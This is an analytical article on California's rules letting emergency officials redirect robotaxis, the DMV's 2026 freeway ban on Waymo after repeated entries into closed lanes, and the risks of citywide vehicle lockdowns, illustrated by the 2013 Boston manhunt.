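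Once a message arrives, the company has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area". The deadline applies to the company's instruction, and the section sets no time by which the cars must be out. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026), an anonymous blog post, therefore wrongly claims that cars must clear the area within 120 seconds. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) may have encouraged the mistake, because it refers to companies directing "their fleets to leave the identified areas within two minutes", where the two minutes could apply to either the instruction or the departure.

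The same release adds that cars already inside the zone must exit, with no stated time limit, and that no others may enter. It warns that violations can lead to permit restrictions or suspension, "depending on the circumstances". An earlier draft of the regulations went further than the statute. According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters pointed this out, and the department agreed and changed the text to match the statute.

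### A warehouse fire

Suppose a fire crew arrives at a burning warehouse in San Francisco, where Waymo and Zoox run cars. The times below are invented, except for the two-minute limit.

| Minutes after the first crew arrives | Step | What can slow it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The crew starts laying hose | |
| 2 | The commander radios for a zone 300 metres around the warehouse | Judging the size of the fire comes first |
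| 4 | A dispatcher sends a message to each company | Other emergency calls, and a separate message for each company |
| 6 | The companies' deadline to instruct their cars | Checking the sender and drawing the zone on a map |
| 6 to 7 | The cars receive the instruction | A crowded or damaged phone network |
| 8 | Cars with a clear road have left | Traffic lights, queues, hoses |
| 64 | The order lapses unless the dispatcher extends it | A dispatcher who is busy or forgets |

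The companies took the full time the law allows here, but that was only two of the eight minutes. The city took four before it sent anything. If one robotaxi enters the area each minute, four have entered by the time the city sends the message and six by the time the companies act on it. Keeping cars away is much easier than getting them out, so the early minutes matter most. A city could save most of them by sending a standard zone with every report of a large fire, then shrinking or enlarging it once the commander had seen the building. Some zones would prove unnecessary, but closing a few streets for a few minutes would do little harm.

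A dispatcher who gives the warehouse's street address but no radius leaves the company to decide how far away its cars should stay. Until July 2028, the company doesn't have to confirm that it received a message, so a dispatcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the company is late or never got the message.

The cars already near the fire are harder to deal with. One may be parked harmlessly at the kerb with hoses across the only way out, and an order to leave could set it driving over the hoses or edging past firefighters in smoke. Live in the Future reports that Zoox recalled its 105 vehicles in July after an empty one drove into a fire scene because it could not detect heavy smoke. It may be best for a parked car like this to stay still, and the official would need to use the phone line to have the company immobilise it, since a geofencing message can only tell cars to leave or avoid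 the area. A sensible order for the whole zone would keep outside cars out and let remote staff decide about each car inside it. The section doesn't require or prevent this.

If a car can't leave, someone has to move it. A firefighter calls through the car's speaker, waits up to 30 seconds for an answer, identifies himself and asks for the controls. If the rest takes as long as it did in Dallas, he could be driving about two and a half minutes after he first called. Crews could be at a fire this size for many hours, and if nobody extends the order after the first hour, the cars can return while the hoses are still in the street.

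### What has happened since July 2026

There is little evidence that officials have used the messages. Live in the Future reported in late July that nobody had sent one yet, but cited no official source. The claim is plausible because a city that gave notice on 1 July could have waited until mid-August for the companies to supply what it needed.

The cars had their first large test under the law on its fourth day, 4 July, when thousands of people went to watch the fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. Some ran out of battery, and the tow trucks took hours to arrive because they were in the same traffic, city officials told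 CBS News (*San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*, 2026).

A geofencing message probably wouldn't have helped by the end of the show, because a car boxed in by other cars can't leave, and human drivers were stuck as well. An order in the afternoon could have kept most of the Waymos away, but nothing sudden or unexpected had happened by then, so an official would have had trouble calling the situation an emergency. The city needed a restriction for a planned event, which section 38751 doesn't provide.

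San Francisco arranged a closure to driverless cars in October for Fleet Week, a naval festival with an air show. For three days, Waymo and Zoox cars had to stay out of a stretch of the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., though taxis, Uber and Lyft could still enter. City officials said they had learned from 4 July and already did the same for events such as the Outside Lands music festival, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* (2026). The mayor has little power to set rules for driverless cars, so such closures presumably depend on the companies' cooperation.

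The largest withdrawal of the autumn came on 23 November, when Waymo paused its whole Bay Area service ahead of storms and flooding. Several of its cars had stalled in heavy rain the week before. The mayor said the city had been talking to the company for several days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). With days of warning, a phone call to the company was enough. A fire gives no such warning, and it is still unknown whether the two-minute duty works in one.

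San Francisco's firefighters filed at least 31 reports of robotaxis obstructing their work between April 2025 and late July 2026, or about two a month, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). GrowSF, an advocacy group that describes itself as a big fan of Waymo, has no obvious reason to exaggerate. This rate is a rough baseline for judging the messages. If they keep cars away from fires, it should fall, unless the fleet grows enough to offset their effect.

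### How the DMV would know

Before the DMV renews or reinstates a company's permit, or lets its cars run in more places or conditions, the company must certify that it meets the phone line, voice link and override requirements. It does not have to certify that it meets the geofencing requirement. The certification is the company's own statement, and it is required only when the company seeks one of these approvals.

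AB 1777 also lets a police officer write a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer judged the car a danger. The law specifies no penalty for a notice, and the police need not send the DMV a copy. According to the Assembly's paper, an officer has no clear way to learn whether the DMV received the notice. Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its reports, so relying on the company to report on itself looks like a mistake that would be easy to fix.

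The April regulations require reports of each "vehicle immobilization", including how many minutes it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. But a stop counts only if the car was in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it, either in person or remotely. At most about 64 of the 1,593 long stops in the blackout would have qualified. A car that blocks a fire engine for five minutes and then drives off by itself would not appear in the figures.

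### What changes in July 2028

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026. It replaces section 38751 on 1 July 2028 with a slightly longer version and adds a new chapter on emergencies. The final bill was much weaker than the one SEIU, the service workers' union, originally wanted.

| Subject | Drafts of spring 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Number of remote staff | At least one for every five robotaxis | No ratio, but staff must be able to respond immediately |
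| Licences and location | In the United States with a California licence, for remote drivers, remote assistants and technicians | In the United States with a licence valid in California, for remote drivers only |
| Override | An emergency steering wheel, later reduced to a way to disable the car and put it in neutral | No new equipment in the car, but remote staff must be able to put a car without manual controls in neutral, move it or switch it off |
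| A car in the way | Gone within 5 minutes if drivable and 30 if not, with penalties from $1,000 | Up to $10,000 if it interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician |

The steering wheel appeared in the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee examined in the spring. In June the California Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended removing the ratio and the five-minute limit. The licence rule no longer covers most staff, partly because only state residents can get a California licence, and the Supreme Court has generally been sceptical of laws that require workers to live in a state. Waymo can therefore keep its remote assistants in the Philippines. The DMV requires assistants to hold a driving licence but accepts foreign ones.

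The main addition is the local incident technician, who comes to the car on the company's behalf and has the authority and ability to drive it or tow it away. Conklin (2026) argued for the League of California Cities, in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, that cities wanted this because existing law did not oblige a company to send anyone. Under SB 1246, a company must dispatch a technician immediately when an official asks for one, or when it learns that a car is stuck, is blocking traffic or emergency access, or has created a hazard. When a shared fault strands a substantial number of cars in one city, the company must tell the city their locations and condition, and send technicians to those it can't recover remotely.

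A technician who is dispatched immediately may still take a long time to arrive. By July 2028, the DMV must publish guidelines on reasonable arrival times that account for traffic and the number of cars the company has in the area. An earlier draft called for regulations with maximum times, but the Transportation Committee objected that nobody can predict traffic well enough to set them. On 4 July, a technician in a tow truck would have been stuck in the same traffic jam. The law would have done more good if it had required companies to station people near an event in advance. The guidelines could still encourage this.

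The $10,000 penalty has attracted the most attention, for example in Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026), but it will probably apply very rarely. A city attorney or county counsel has to sue, and the court decides whether to impose a penalty and may consider causes beyond the company's control. The 30 minutes run from the official's request for a technician, so earlier waiting, such as a dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold, doesn't count. None of the takeovers described so far would clearly have led to a penalty. The car on Nueces Street was gone within about three minutes. The Highway Patrol officer on Interstate 280 took about 30 minutes to get into the Waymo and move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, so his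 case would have been borderline even if he had asked for a technician at once.

A smaller penalty may matter more. A court can impose up to $5,000 each time a company fails to dispatch a technician immediately, even if no official asked for one, as long as the company already knew that its car was in the way. This gives companies a reason to keep crews nearby. But under this penalty they still pay nothing when a police officer spends five minutes moving the car, which is how most of these incidents end.

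SB 1246 also requires companies to acknowledge a geofencing message within two minutes and to secure enough network capacity for the most remote sessions they expect to run at once. Companies don't have to respond immediately during a wider failure of the phone network. That exception is reasonable, but it removes the duty in the kind of disaster where many cars are most likely to need help.

California's Commission on Peace Officer Standards and Training, which sets standards for police training, will write requirements for the override training and written guidance that companies provide, and will certify both. It will also develop an optional course on driverless vehicles for police. The course wouldn't reach every officer who meets a stopped robotaxi, but certified guidance might give companies' instructions a common form. Traffic and parking enforcement staff will count as emergency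 officials under the new chapter, so they can also ask for a technician.

### The industry's objections

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association's argument for waiting to see how the July 2026 rules worked was stronger in June, before those rules took effect, than it is now that the new duties don't start until 2028. Two years of experience with the phone line should show whether the 30-second limit is enough, if someone records how long officials wait and what happens after the call is answered.

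Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected that the bill imposed arbitrary numbers instead of requiring results (*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*). This was a fair criticism of the staffing ratio, and it still applies to the rule about who may employ technicians. A contractor must have at least 50 of them or use a towing firm that already has an arrangement with a public agency. The Assembly's communications committee had called the 50-technician minimum "seemingly arbitrary", since a small towing firm nearby might reach the car first. The towing option in the final text partly addresses that concern. The committee had also warned that an early definition of a fleetwide emergency, any event that could affect "multiple" cars, might overwhelm dispatchers with notices about minor faults. The signed law raises the threshold to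 a substantial number of cars in one local jurisdiction.

The legal objection is that California lacks the authority to make some of these rules. Federal law sets safety standards for vehicle design and generally pre-empts inconsistent state standards, leaving them without force. States have long decided who may drive and how traffic moves. A phone line, a deadline for answering it and a duty to send a technician all look like rules about operating cars. A compulsory steering wheel is plainly a design rule, as was the draft provision that had the Highway Patrol approve override systems. The Transportation Committee singled out that provision as unusual for a state.

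The final text mostly regulates operation rather than design. It allows cars without steering wheels but sets out what remote staff must be able to do with them. The DMV may not permit the deployment of a car whose remote staff lack these abilities, and a car can't be shifted into neutral remotely unless its maker has built it to allow that. Tesla and Zoox, which both build cars without steering wheels and opposed the bill in June, could still argue that this is in effect a design standard. Their case would be weaker than it was against the steering wheel provision, because the law again joins the listed abilities with "or". A company whose staff could only switch a car off might satisfy the wording, but it would then have to send a technician or a tow truck if the car was in the way.

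### Texas and Congress

Texas's rules, in force since May, followed incidents in which robotaxis blocked emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). They rely on the company's plan for emergency officials and on the state's power to withdraw its authorisation. California also writes specific duties into law and, from 2028, lets cities sue companies over some of them. Austin can ask for a zone around a shooting but has no rule of its own to enforce a deadline, so its dispatchers have much less to rely on than California's.

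A federal bill would apply similar rules nationwide. Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from San Mateo, near San Francisco, announced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act on 28 July and introduced it as H.R. 10033 on 3 August. It would require standardised emergency guides and a hotline staffed around the clock, and would give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how the cars must support emergency crews. GrowSF says it would require companies to comply with geofence requests within two minutes. *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents*, in The Voice of San Francisco, reports that local officials could also issue geofencing notices for major events. This would address the fireworks problem that California's definition of an emergency leaves unresolved.

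The standard guides would partly meet the request of Tom Dwiggins, the Arizona fire chief, and a federal rule could set design requirements for the cars without risk of pre-emption. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), written by lawyers at Holland & Knight, describes the bill as unlikely to advance in this Congress, though lawmakers could include it in a future transport funding law.

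## California bars Waymo from freeways, November 2026

While Congress considers a national rule, California's DMV barred Waymo's whole driverless fleet from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" and cited two incidents. On 5 November three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country.

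### Three fixes that did not last

Waymo's cars had been driving into closed freeway lanes since April. The dates below up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account. Most later dates come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six Waymos drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix |
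| 18 May | Seven enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software in 3,871 cars and begins to resume freeway driving |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides return, starting in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo makes another update, meant to keep cars away from closed lanes |
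| 9 November | Three more Waymos enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | The DMV issues its order |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, which appear to cover all 4,488 of its cars |

The eight incidents presumably include the three cars near Burlingame. Waymo had a remedy in place each time. After the April incidents it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them, but seven cars entered closed lanes the following month. The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the 6 November update failed within three days.

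Waymo said the May incidents happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. In the second case, a manoeuvre meant to avoid danger had an irrational result. The recall report doesn't name the hazards, but a car might, for example, have moved away from a truck that was merging too close and ended up between the cones, where people could be working on foot.

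Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo with his fiancée that month, wrote that it accelerated to highway speeds among construction trucks while police chased it, and that he "felt utterly helpless", according to SFist (2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. Waymo confirms in its filing that its cars drove between cones and could do so at speed. It doesn't mention a chase, though its listed fixes include responding better to emergency vehicles in construction zones.

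### What the software may have made of the patrol cars

On 6 November the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280, with patrol cars slowing traffic and holding it behind them while a crew cleared debris from the road ahead. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) describes a video that passengers in another vehicle took from the first row of traffic. The Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, then officers closed the gap and it settled back into the line.

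Other accounts describe more aggressive driving. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) describes the car speeding past stopped traffic, at one point with its turn signal on, and Rivers writes that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, the highway patrol confirmed that several officers had used their vehicles to block the car and said the agency had not been in contact with Waymo. It was unclear whether anyone was in the car.

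None of these accounts includes an explanation from Waymo, but the software may have treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes the patrol cars weaving to slow the traffic, and the normal response to a slow vehicle on a freeway is to signal, change lanes and pass.

The software may instead have recognised the police cars and applied the wrong rule to them. California requires drivers approaching a stationary emergency vehicle with flashing lights to move over a lane if they safely can, or slow down. This protects officers parked at the roadside. But if patrol cars are holding traffic back, a car that moves over to pass them drives towards the people they are protecting. The Waymo that blocked Nueces Street in Austin had apparently recognised and yielded to an ambulance, so a wrong rule seems at least as likely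 as a failure to recognise the police.

The video can't settle this, because either mistake would send the car towards the gap. The car's eventual compliance doesn't show that the software understood the officers, because ordinary collision avoidance would have kept it behind them once there was no gap left. The June fix may not have applied, since it improves the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and a traffic break for debris need not involve cones or signs.

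The officers took over the car by putting their own vehicles in front of it. This required no badge check, phone call or help from Waymo, and nothing else would have been fast enough. Blocking a car this way is dangerous, though, because the officer relies on the car behind to brake.

One of the November recalls does concern police directions, but at intersections. It came after a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably describes the same crash. In Austin in May, a Waymo stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear, then drove in and collided with another car. No injuries were reported. The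 software may have stopped acting on the officer's signal once it could no longer see the officer, whereas a human driver would normally assume the signal still applied. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

### An order to a whole fleet

The DMV's order is a takeover because the department, instead of Waymo, now decides where the cars may go. The department changes the conditions of Waymo's permits, and Waymo has to make its cars comply, so the department never controls a car directly. The order covers every freeway in California and has no end date, whereas a police officer's order moves one car and an emergency geofencing message covers one area for a limited time.

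Until this year, the California DMV's main options were to suspend a permit or persuade the company. Its April 2026 regulations allow narrower restrictions. The DMV lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, and it can also restrict a fleet's hours or require a human on board.

In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. About six weeks later, one of the remaining cars dragged a pedestrian. Halving a fleet roughly halves how often a software defect causes trouble, but every car still on the road has the defect. The freeway order is a more effective response to the problem with closed freeway lanes because it removes Waymo's cars from the only place where the problem occurs, while letting them keep running on other streets.

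The DMV could have banned only night-time freeway driving. That would probably have prevented many of the incidents, because road crews do much of their freeway work at night, but a car could still have met a traffic break in the daytime. The order applies only to driverless cars, so in practice it requires a human at the wheel, which would deal with both roadwork and traffic breaks. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

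The department acted six days after the Burlingame incident. In 2023 it took three weeks to suspend Cruise's permits, partly because Cruise had not mentioned the dragging. Acting quickly can only help prevent later incidents, because a car already among the cones would have left them, or hit someone, long before a regulator heard about it. The order became public only on 17 November, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it, according to Freedom Bunker. Until then, riders in other states had no way of knowing that a regulator had called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard.

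Waymo says it paused freeway rides elsewhere to evaluate its performance. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the pause affects all five areas that had freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

The DMV has given no timetable for lifting the order. Waymo must first show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Three earlier remedies did not last, so it is reasonable to ask for proof before allowing a fourth. On 30 November Waymo was still working on a software fix for closed lanes, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

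### The federal letter

On 8 July, four months before the order, NHTSA wrote to developers of automated vehicles that emergency scenes are not rare exceptions. That is true for a fleet, though a single driver may go months without encountering a fire hose or a closed road. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. At a hypothetical rate of one emergency scene per 10,000 trips, its cars would encounter more than 50 a week.

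The letter did not take any cars off the road. Kevin Mullin's bill followed within a month. Waymo's November recall over police directions addresses part of the same problem, but the company attributes the recall to a collision, not to the letter.

NHTSA has gone further where it suspects a specific defect. In the week of the DMV's order, it opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles that might pass stopped school buses. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed a fix, so that fix also seems to have failed. But NHTSA does not license robotaxi services, so it can't attach conditions to a permit as the DMV did.

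### What it costs to keep the cars off freeways

If human drivers replace the robotaxis, some of them will crash. Waymo calculates that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026. The human crash rate in that comparison is an estimate that depends on which roads and hours count as comparable and on how many crashes go unreported.

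Independent work supports the direction of the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figure of 68% fewer crashes counts only the kind that people normally report to police, which makes it easier to compare Waymo with human drivers. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars.

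None of this shows how safe the cars are on freeways. Waymo had run its public freeway service for only about six months by June, so most of the 270 million miles must have been on other streets. The mileage is also too small to conclude much about deaths. At the US rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, about three would be expected over that distance.

A rough calculation shows how much the pause might cost. Apart from Waymo's 82% and its half a million weekly trips, the numbers are invented:

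- One trip in ten used a freeway, for 20 miles. The fleet therefore gives up a million freeway miles a week.
- Human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles.
- Human drivers now cover all of those miles.

Human drivers would then have one injury crash a week on those miles, compared with 0.18 for Waymo, so the pause adds 0.82 a week, or about eight in ten weeks. To break even, the pause would have to prevent about eight injury crashes over that time that are caused by closed lanes and traffic breaks and not already counted in Waymo's rate.

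Waymos entered closed lanes 11 times in the 40 days to 9 November, or nearly twice a week, without a collision. The following table gives the share of such entries that would have to end in an injury crash for the pause to break even, and the probability that all 11 entries would end harmlessly if that share were correct.

| Waymo's advantage over humans on freeways | Injury crashes added per week | Share of entries that must cause an injury crash | Probability of 11 harmless entries |
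|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.82 | 43% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 26% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 10% | 30% |

If Waymo's safety advantage is as large on freeways as elsewhere, the pause probably causes more injury crashes than it prevents. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the last column, because cars that entered the same closure are not separate tests. Some riders will still take a Waymo, on slower streets, which changes the pause's effect on injury crashes.

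But many injury crashes leave someone with only a sore neck, while a car that drives into a road crew at speed could kill several people. If a crash in a closed lane did ten times as much harm as an average injury crash, only about 4% of entries would need to cause one for the pause to prevent as much harm as it caused, assuming the 82% advantage. At that rate, there would be about a 60% chance that all eleven entries were harmless. The case for the order therefore depends on how severe such a crash would be.

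Stopping the whole fleet would have been much harder to justify. Suppose Waymo's cars also drive 2.5 million miles a week on city streets, where humans have four injury crashes per million miles. Handing those miles to human drivers would add about eight injury crashes a week, ten times as many as the freeway pause adds, and would not keep any more cars out of closed freeway lanes.

Better data could replace most of these assumptions. The DMV's April rules already require companies to report the miles their cars travel. Before lifting the order, the DMV could ask Waymo to report its freeway miles and crashes separately from those on other roads.

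## The Boston lockdown of 2013 and the misuse of a power to stop cars

California's freeway order covered one company's cars, and anyone it inconvenienced could still drive or take a taxi. If most cars were driverless, a similar order could halt a whole city. Noah Goodall's paper on citywide lockdowns is mainly about this danger. His main example is Boston on 19 April 2013, when officials emptied the streets without the help of driverless cars or a legal order.

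### A request that emptied the streets

Four days earlier, two bombs had killed three people and injured 264 at the Boston Marathon. Late on 18 April the suspects, two brothers, killed a police officer and hijacked a Mercedes. Police located the car through its manufacturer's tracking system and fought a gun battle with the brothers in the suburb of Watertown. One brother died. The other, Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, drove off, abandoned the car half a mile (800 metres) away and fled on foot.

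The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *After Action Report for the Response to the 2013 Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014) gives the timing. At 1:57 a.m. Watertown's police asked residents to stay at home. At 5:45 a.m. officials extended the request to neighbouring communities and announced that they had shut the whole public transport system. They extended the request to all of Boston at 7:59 a.m. and lifted it at 6:03 p.m. Goodall's figure of 16 hours is right for Watertown, but the lockdown lasted about ten hours in most of Boston.

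Governor Deval Patrick said "We're asking people to shelter in place", according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013). Nearly everyone complied, but some residents experienced the request as an order. A year later nobody had sued, though Gabriel Camacho of Watertown told New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) that police had ordered six of his neighbours out of their homes at gunpoint, handcuffed them and questioned them for up to two hours.

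MassINC Polling Group (2013) found that 91% of about 500 Massachusetts residents approved of the lockdown. It polled them from 23 to 27 April, after Tsarnaev's arrest, and people might have been less sure while he was still free. Opinion was more divided in a national Washington Post poll that Goodall cites, in which 48% worried that the government would go too far in its investigation, at the expense of constitutional rights, and 41% worried that it would not go far enough.

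It isn't clear how much the lockdown helped. A Watertown resident found Tsarnaev hiding in a boat in his yard, outside the area that officers had cordoned off, and called the police 39 minutes after officials lifted the request to stay indoors. The Washington Post's *Was the police response to the Boston bombing really appropriate?* calls this a conventional capture for such a massive show of force. The lockdown may have kept an armed man from hijacking another car or hurting someone.

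Goodall cites estimates that the lockdown cost $250 million to $330 million, a quarter to a third of what the Boston region produces in a day, mostly because shops and offices closed. Some of that business only moved to another day. Enforcing a compulsory lockdown would have cost more. Boston has one police officer for every 317 residents, or one on duty for every 634 if officers work 12-hour shifts. Goodall applies a common standard for crowds, one officer per 100 people, and concludes that the city would need about six times as many. That is probably too high, because people sitting at home need less watching than a crowd, but Boston already spends a fifth of its payroll on police.

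He also writes that 19,000 National Guard troops deployed that day. The state's report mentions only 120 armed military police from the Guard and more than 2,500 officers from 116 agencies, most of whom had no specific task. Boston managed with so few because the public cooperated. American authorities did not lock down cities during the manhunts after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Atlanta Olympics bombing of 1996 or the Washington-area sniper attacks of 2002.

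### How driverless cars would make it cheaper

Goodall argues that driverless cars would remove much of the work of enforcement. If a few companies controlled most of the cars, a government would only have to persuade or compel those companies. In 2023 Waymo and Cruise accounted for 99% of the driverless miles in California. A government might not even have to ask the companies, because transport agencies already send road closures to mapping services automatically, and the cars might obey a false closure like any other.

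In a car without a steering wheel, the passenger could not overrule the software, and remote staff could not help everyone at once. Goodall estimates that about 147,000 vehicles are on Boston's roads at any moment, and that about 19,000 remote operators would be enough for every car in the United States on a normal day.

He concludes that governments may restrict travel more often, for longer and over wider areas. But closing a city would still be expensive even with cheaper enforcement, because shops lose the same sales whether police or software keep their customers away. Governments would be more tempted to impose small restrictions that cost the economy little, such as a night curfew in one district or a closure around a protest.

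San Francisco's Fleet Week closure, which kept out robotaxis but not taxis, was a mild case. Keeping human drivers out would also have taken barriers and officers. For now, people who lose a robotaxi can find another ride, which limits the harm, but other rides will be harder to find as human drivers become scarcer.

A lockdown that froze cars where they stood would also block ambulances. Parked police cars caused a similar problem on a small scale in Watertown after the gun battle, when they delayed the pursuit of Tsarnaev and got in the way of an ambulance carrying a critically wounded officer. Any order to stop a whole fleet would have to let the cars finish their trips or park first.

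### Testing Goodall's criteria against Boston

Goodall proposes criteria, taken partly from public-health ethics, for lockdowns that use automated vehicles. The Boston lockdown is a fairly easy test of these criteria, because officials had public support and seem to have acted in good faith.

| Goodall's criterion | What happened in Boston |
|---|---|
| Elected leaders decide, on commanders' advice | The governor and the mayor accepted the commanders' proposal on a call at 5:15 a.m., and officials announced it at 5:45 |
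| Seek voluntary compliance first | The lockdown remained a request |
| Restrict the smallest area and the fewest kinds of travel | The transit agency could not close only the stations and bus routes near the search, so all of them closed |
| Make exceptions for essential workers and medical needs | Hospitals got conflicting advice until 12:34 p.m., when health officials made clear that essential staff could travel to work |
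| Review the need regularly and set an end | Nobody set an end time, and commanders began to reconsider the request at 4:30 p.m. |

Boston's taxis were the closest thing the city had to a robotaxi fleet. At 7:15 a.m. commanders heard that a taxi had picked up a suspicious person in Watertown, and that the driver's name seemed to be on a terrorist watch list. An hour later, partly because of this report, officials suspended all taxi service in Boston. Police in Connecticut stopped and searched a train that they thought the passenger might have boarded, and had cleared it by 9 a.m. The driver was not on the watch list; someone had misspelled his name.

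Most of the criteria would not have prevented this mistake. The commanders could have sincerely said that stopping all taxis was the least restrictive safe option, because "least restrictive" leaves the judgement to people acting in a hurry. An expiry time takes effect without anyone having to make that judgement. If the taxi order had lapsed after two hours, it would have ended at 10:15 a.m. unless somebody had found a reason to renew it, and by then the train search had already found nothing. Under the same limit, the request to all of Boston would have needed five renewals.

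Renewals can become automatic too, so a judge should have to approve any extension beyond the first day or so. Exceptions have to be in place before the emergency. If the cars' software already allowed trips to hospitals during a lockdown, nobody would have to draft guidance for nurses on the day. These two criteria could bind a government acting in a hurry if a legislature wrote them into law and the companies built them into their systems. The other criteria would mainly help a court or an inquiry judge the government afterwards.

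The preference for voluntary compliance would be the easiest to evade. A mayor in Massachusetts must give two hours' notice of a curfew but can make a request without notice. If a mayor asked the car companies to stop their cars and they agreed, the passengers would have no choice, so the law should treat such a request as an order.

### Who is detained when police stop one car

Police are far more likely to stop a single car than all the cars in a city. In the United States, a traffic stop is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. Police need at least reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest somebody is breaking the law. In *Automated Seizures* (2019), the law professor Elizabeth Joh points out that a stop has always meant making a driver halt, and considers what happens when police can halt a connected car remotely or automatically.

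When police stop a car that has no driver, they detain the passenger. The Supreme Court held in *Brendlin v. California* (2007) that a traffic stop seizes the passengers as well as the driver, so a passenger can challenge it in court. The Court distinguished this from being stuck in traffic because police have pulled over somebody else. An officer needs no suspicion of anyone to wave a robotaxi away from a fire, because that is directing traffic, but does need suspicion to stop the car and question its passenger.

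Police may stop a driverless car for reasons unrelated to its passenger. In April 2022 San Francisco police tried to stop a driverless Cruise car that had failed to turn on its headlights, according to UC Davis School of Law's *TechCrunch Quotes Professor Joh on Police Stops of Autonomous Vehicles*. The car moved off again while officers were standing beside it. Cruise said the car moved for safety, but The Autopian's *Watch What Happens When Police Pull Over a Cruise Driverless Car* doubted that this was the safest choice.

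Nobody was in that car. If there had been a passenger, the stop would have lawfully detained them over a fault that only Cruise could fix, but perhaps not for long. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that police may not prolong a traffic stop beyond its purpose without reasonable suspicion of something else. In a stop for a missing headlight, the officer would need to contact the company and keep the car off the road, and the passenger should then be free to leave.

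Police can also have grounds that concern the passenger, and Pearl lists suspicious behaviour, an unfastened seat belt and a credible tip in *The Fourth Amendment in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*. Because the cars will obey traffic law, she expects an end to most pretext stops, in which an officer uses a minor traffic offence as an excuse to investigate something else. That would be a gain, because officers' discretion over whom to stop makes racial profiling easier, as Woods (2022) argues in *Conventional Traffic Policing in the Age of Automated Driving*.

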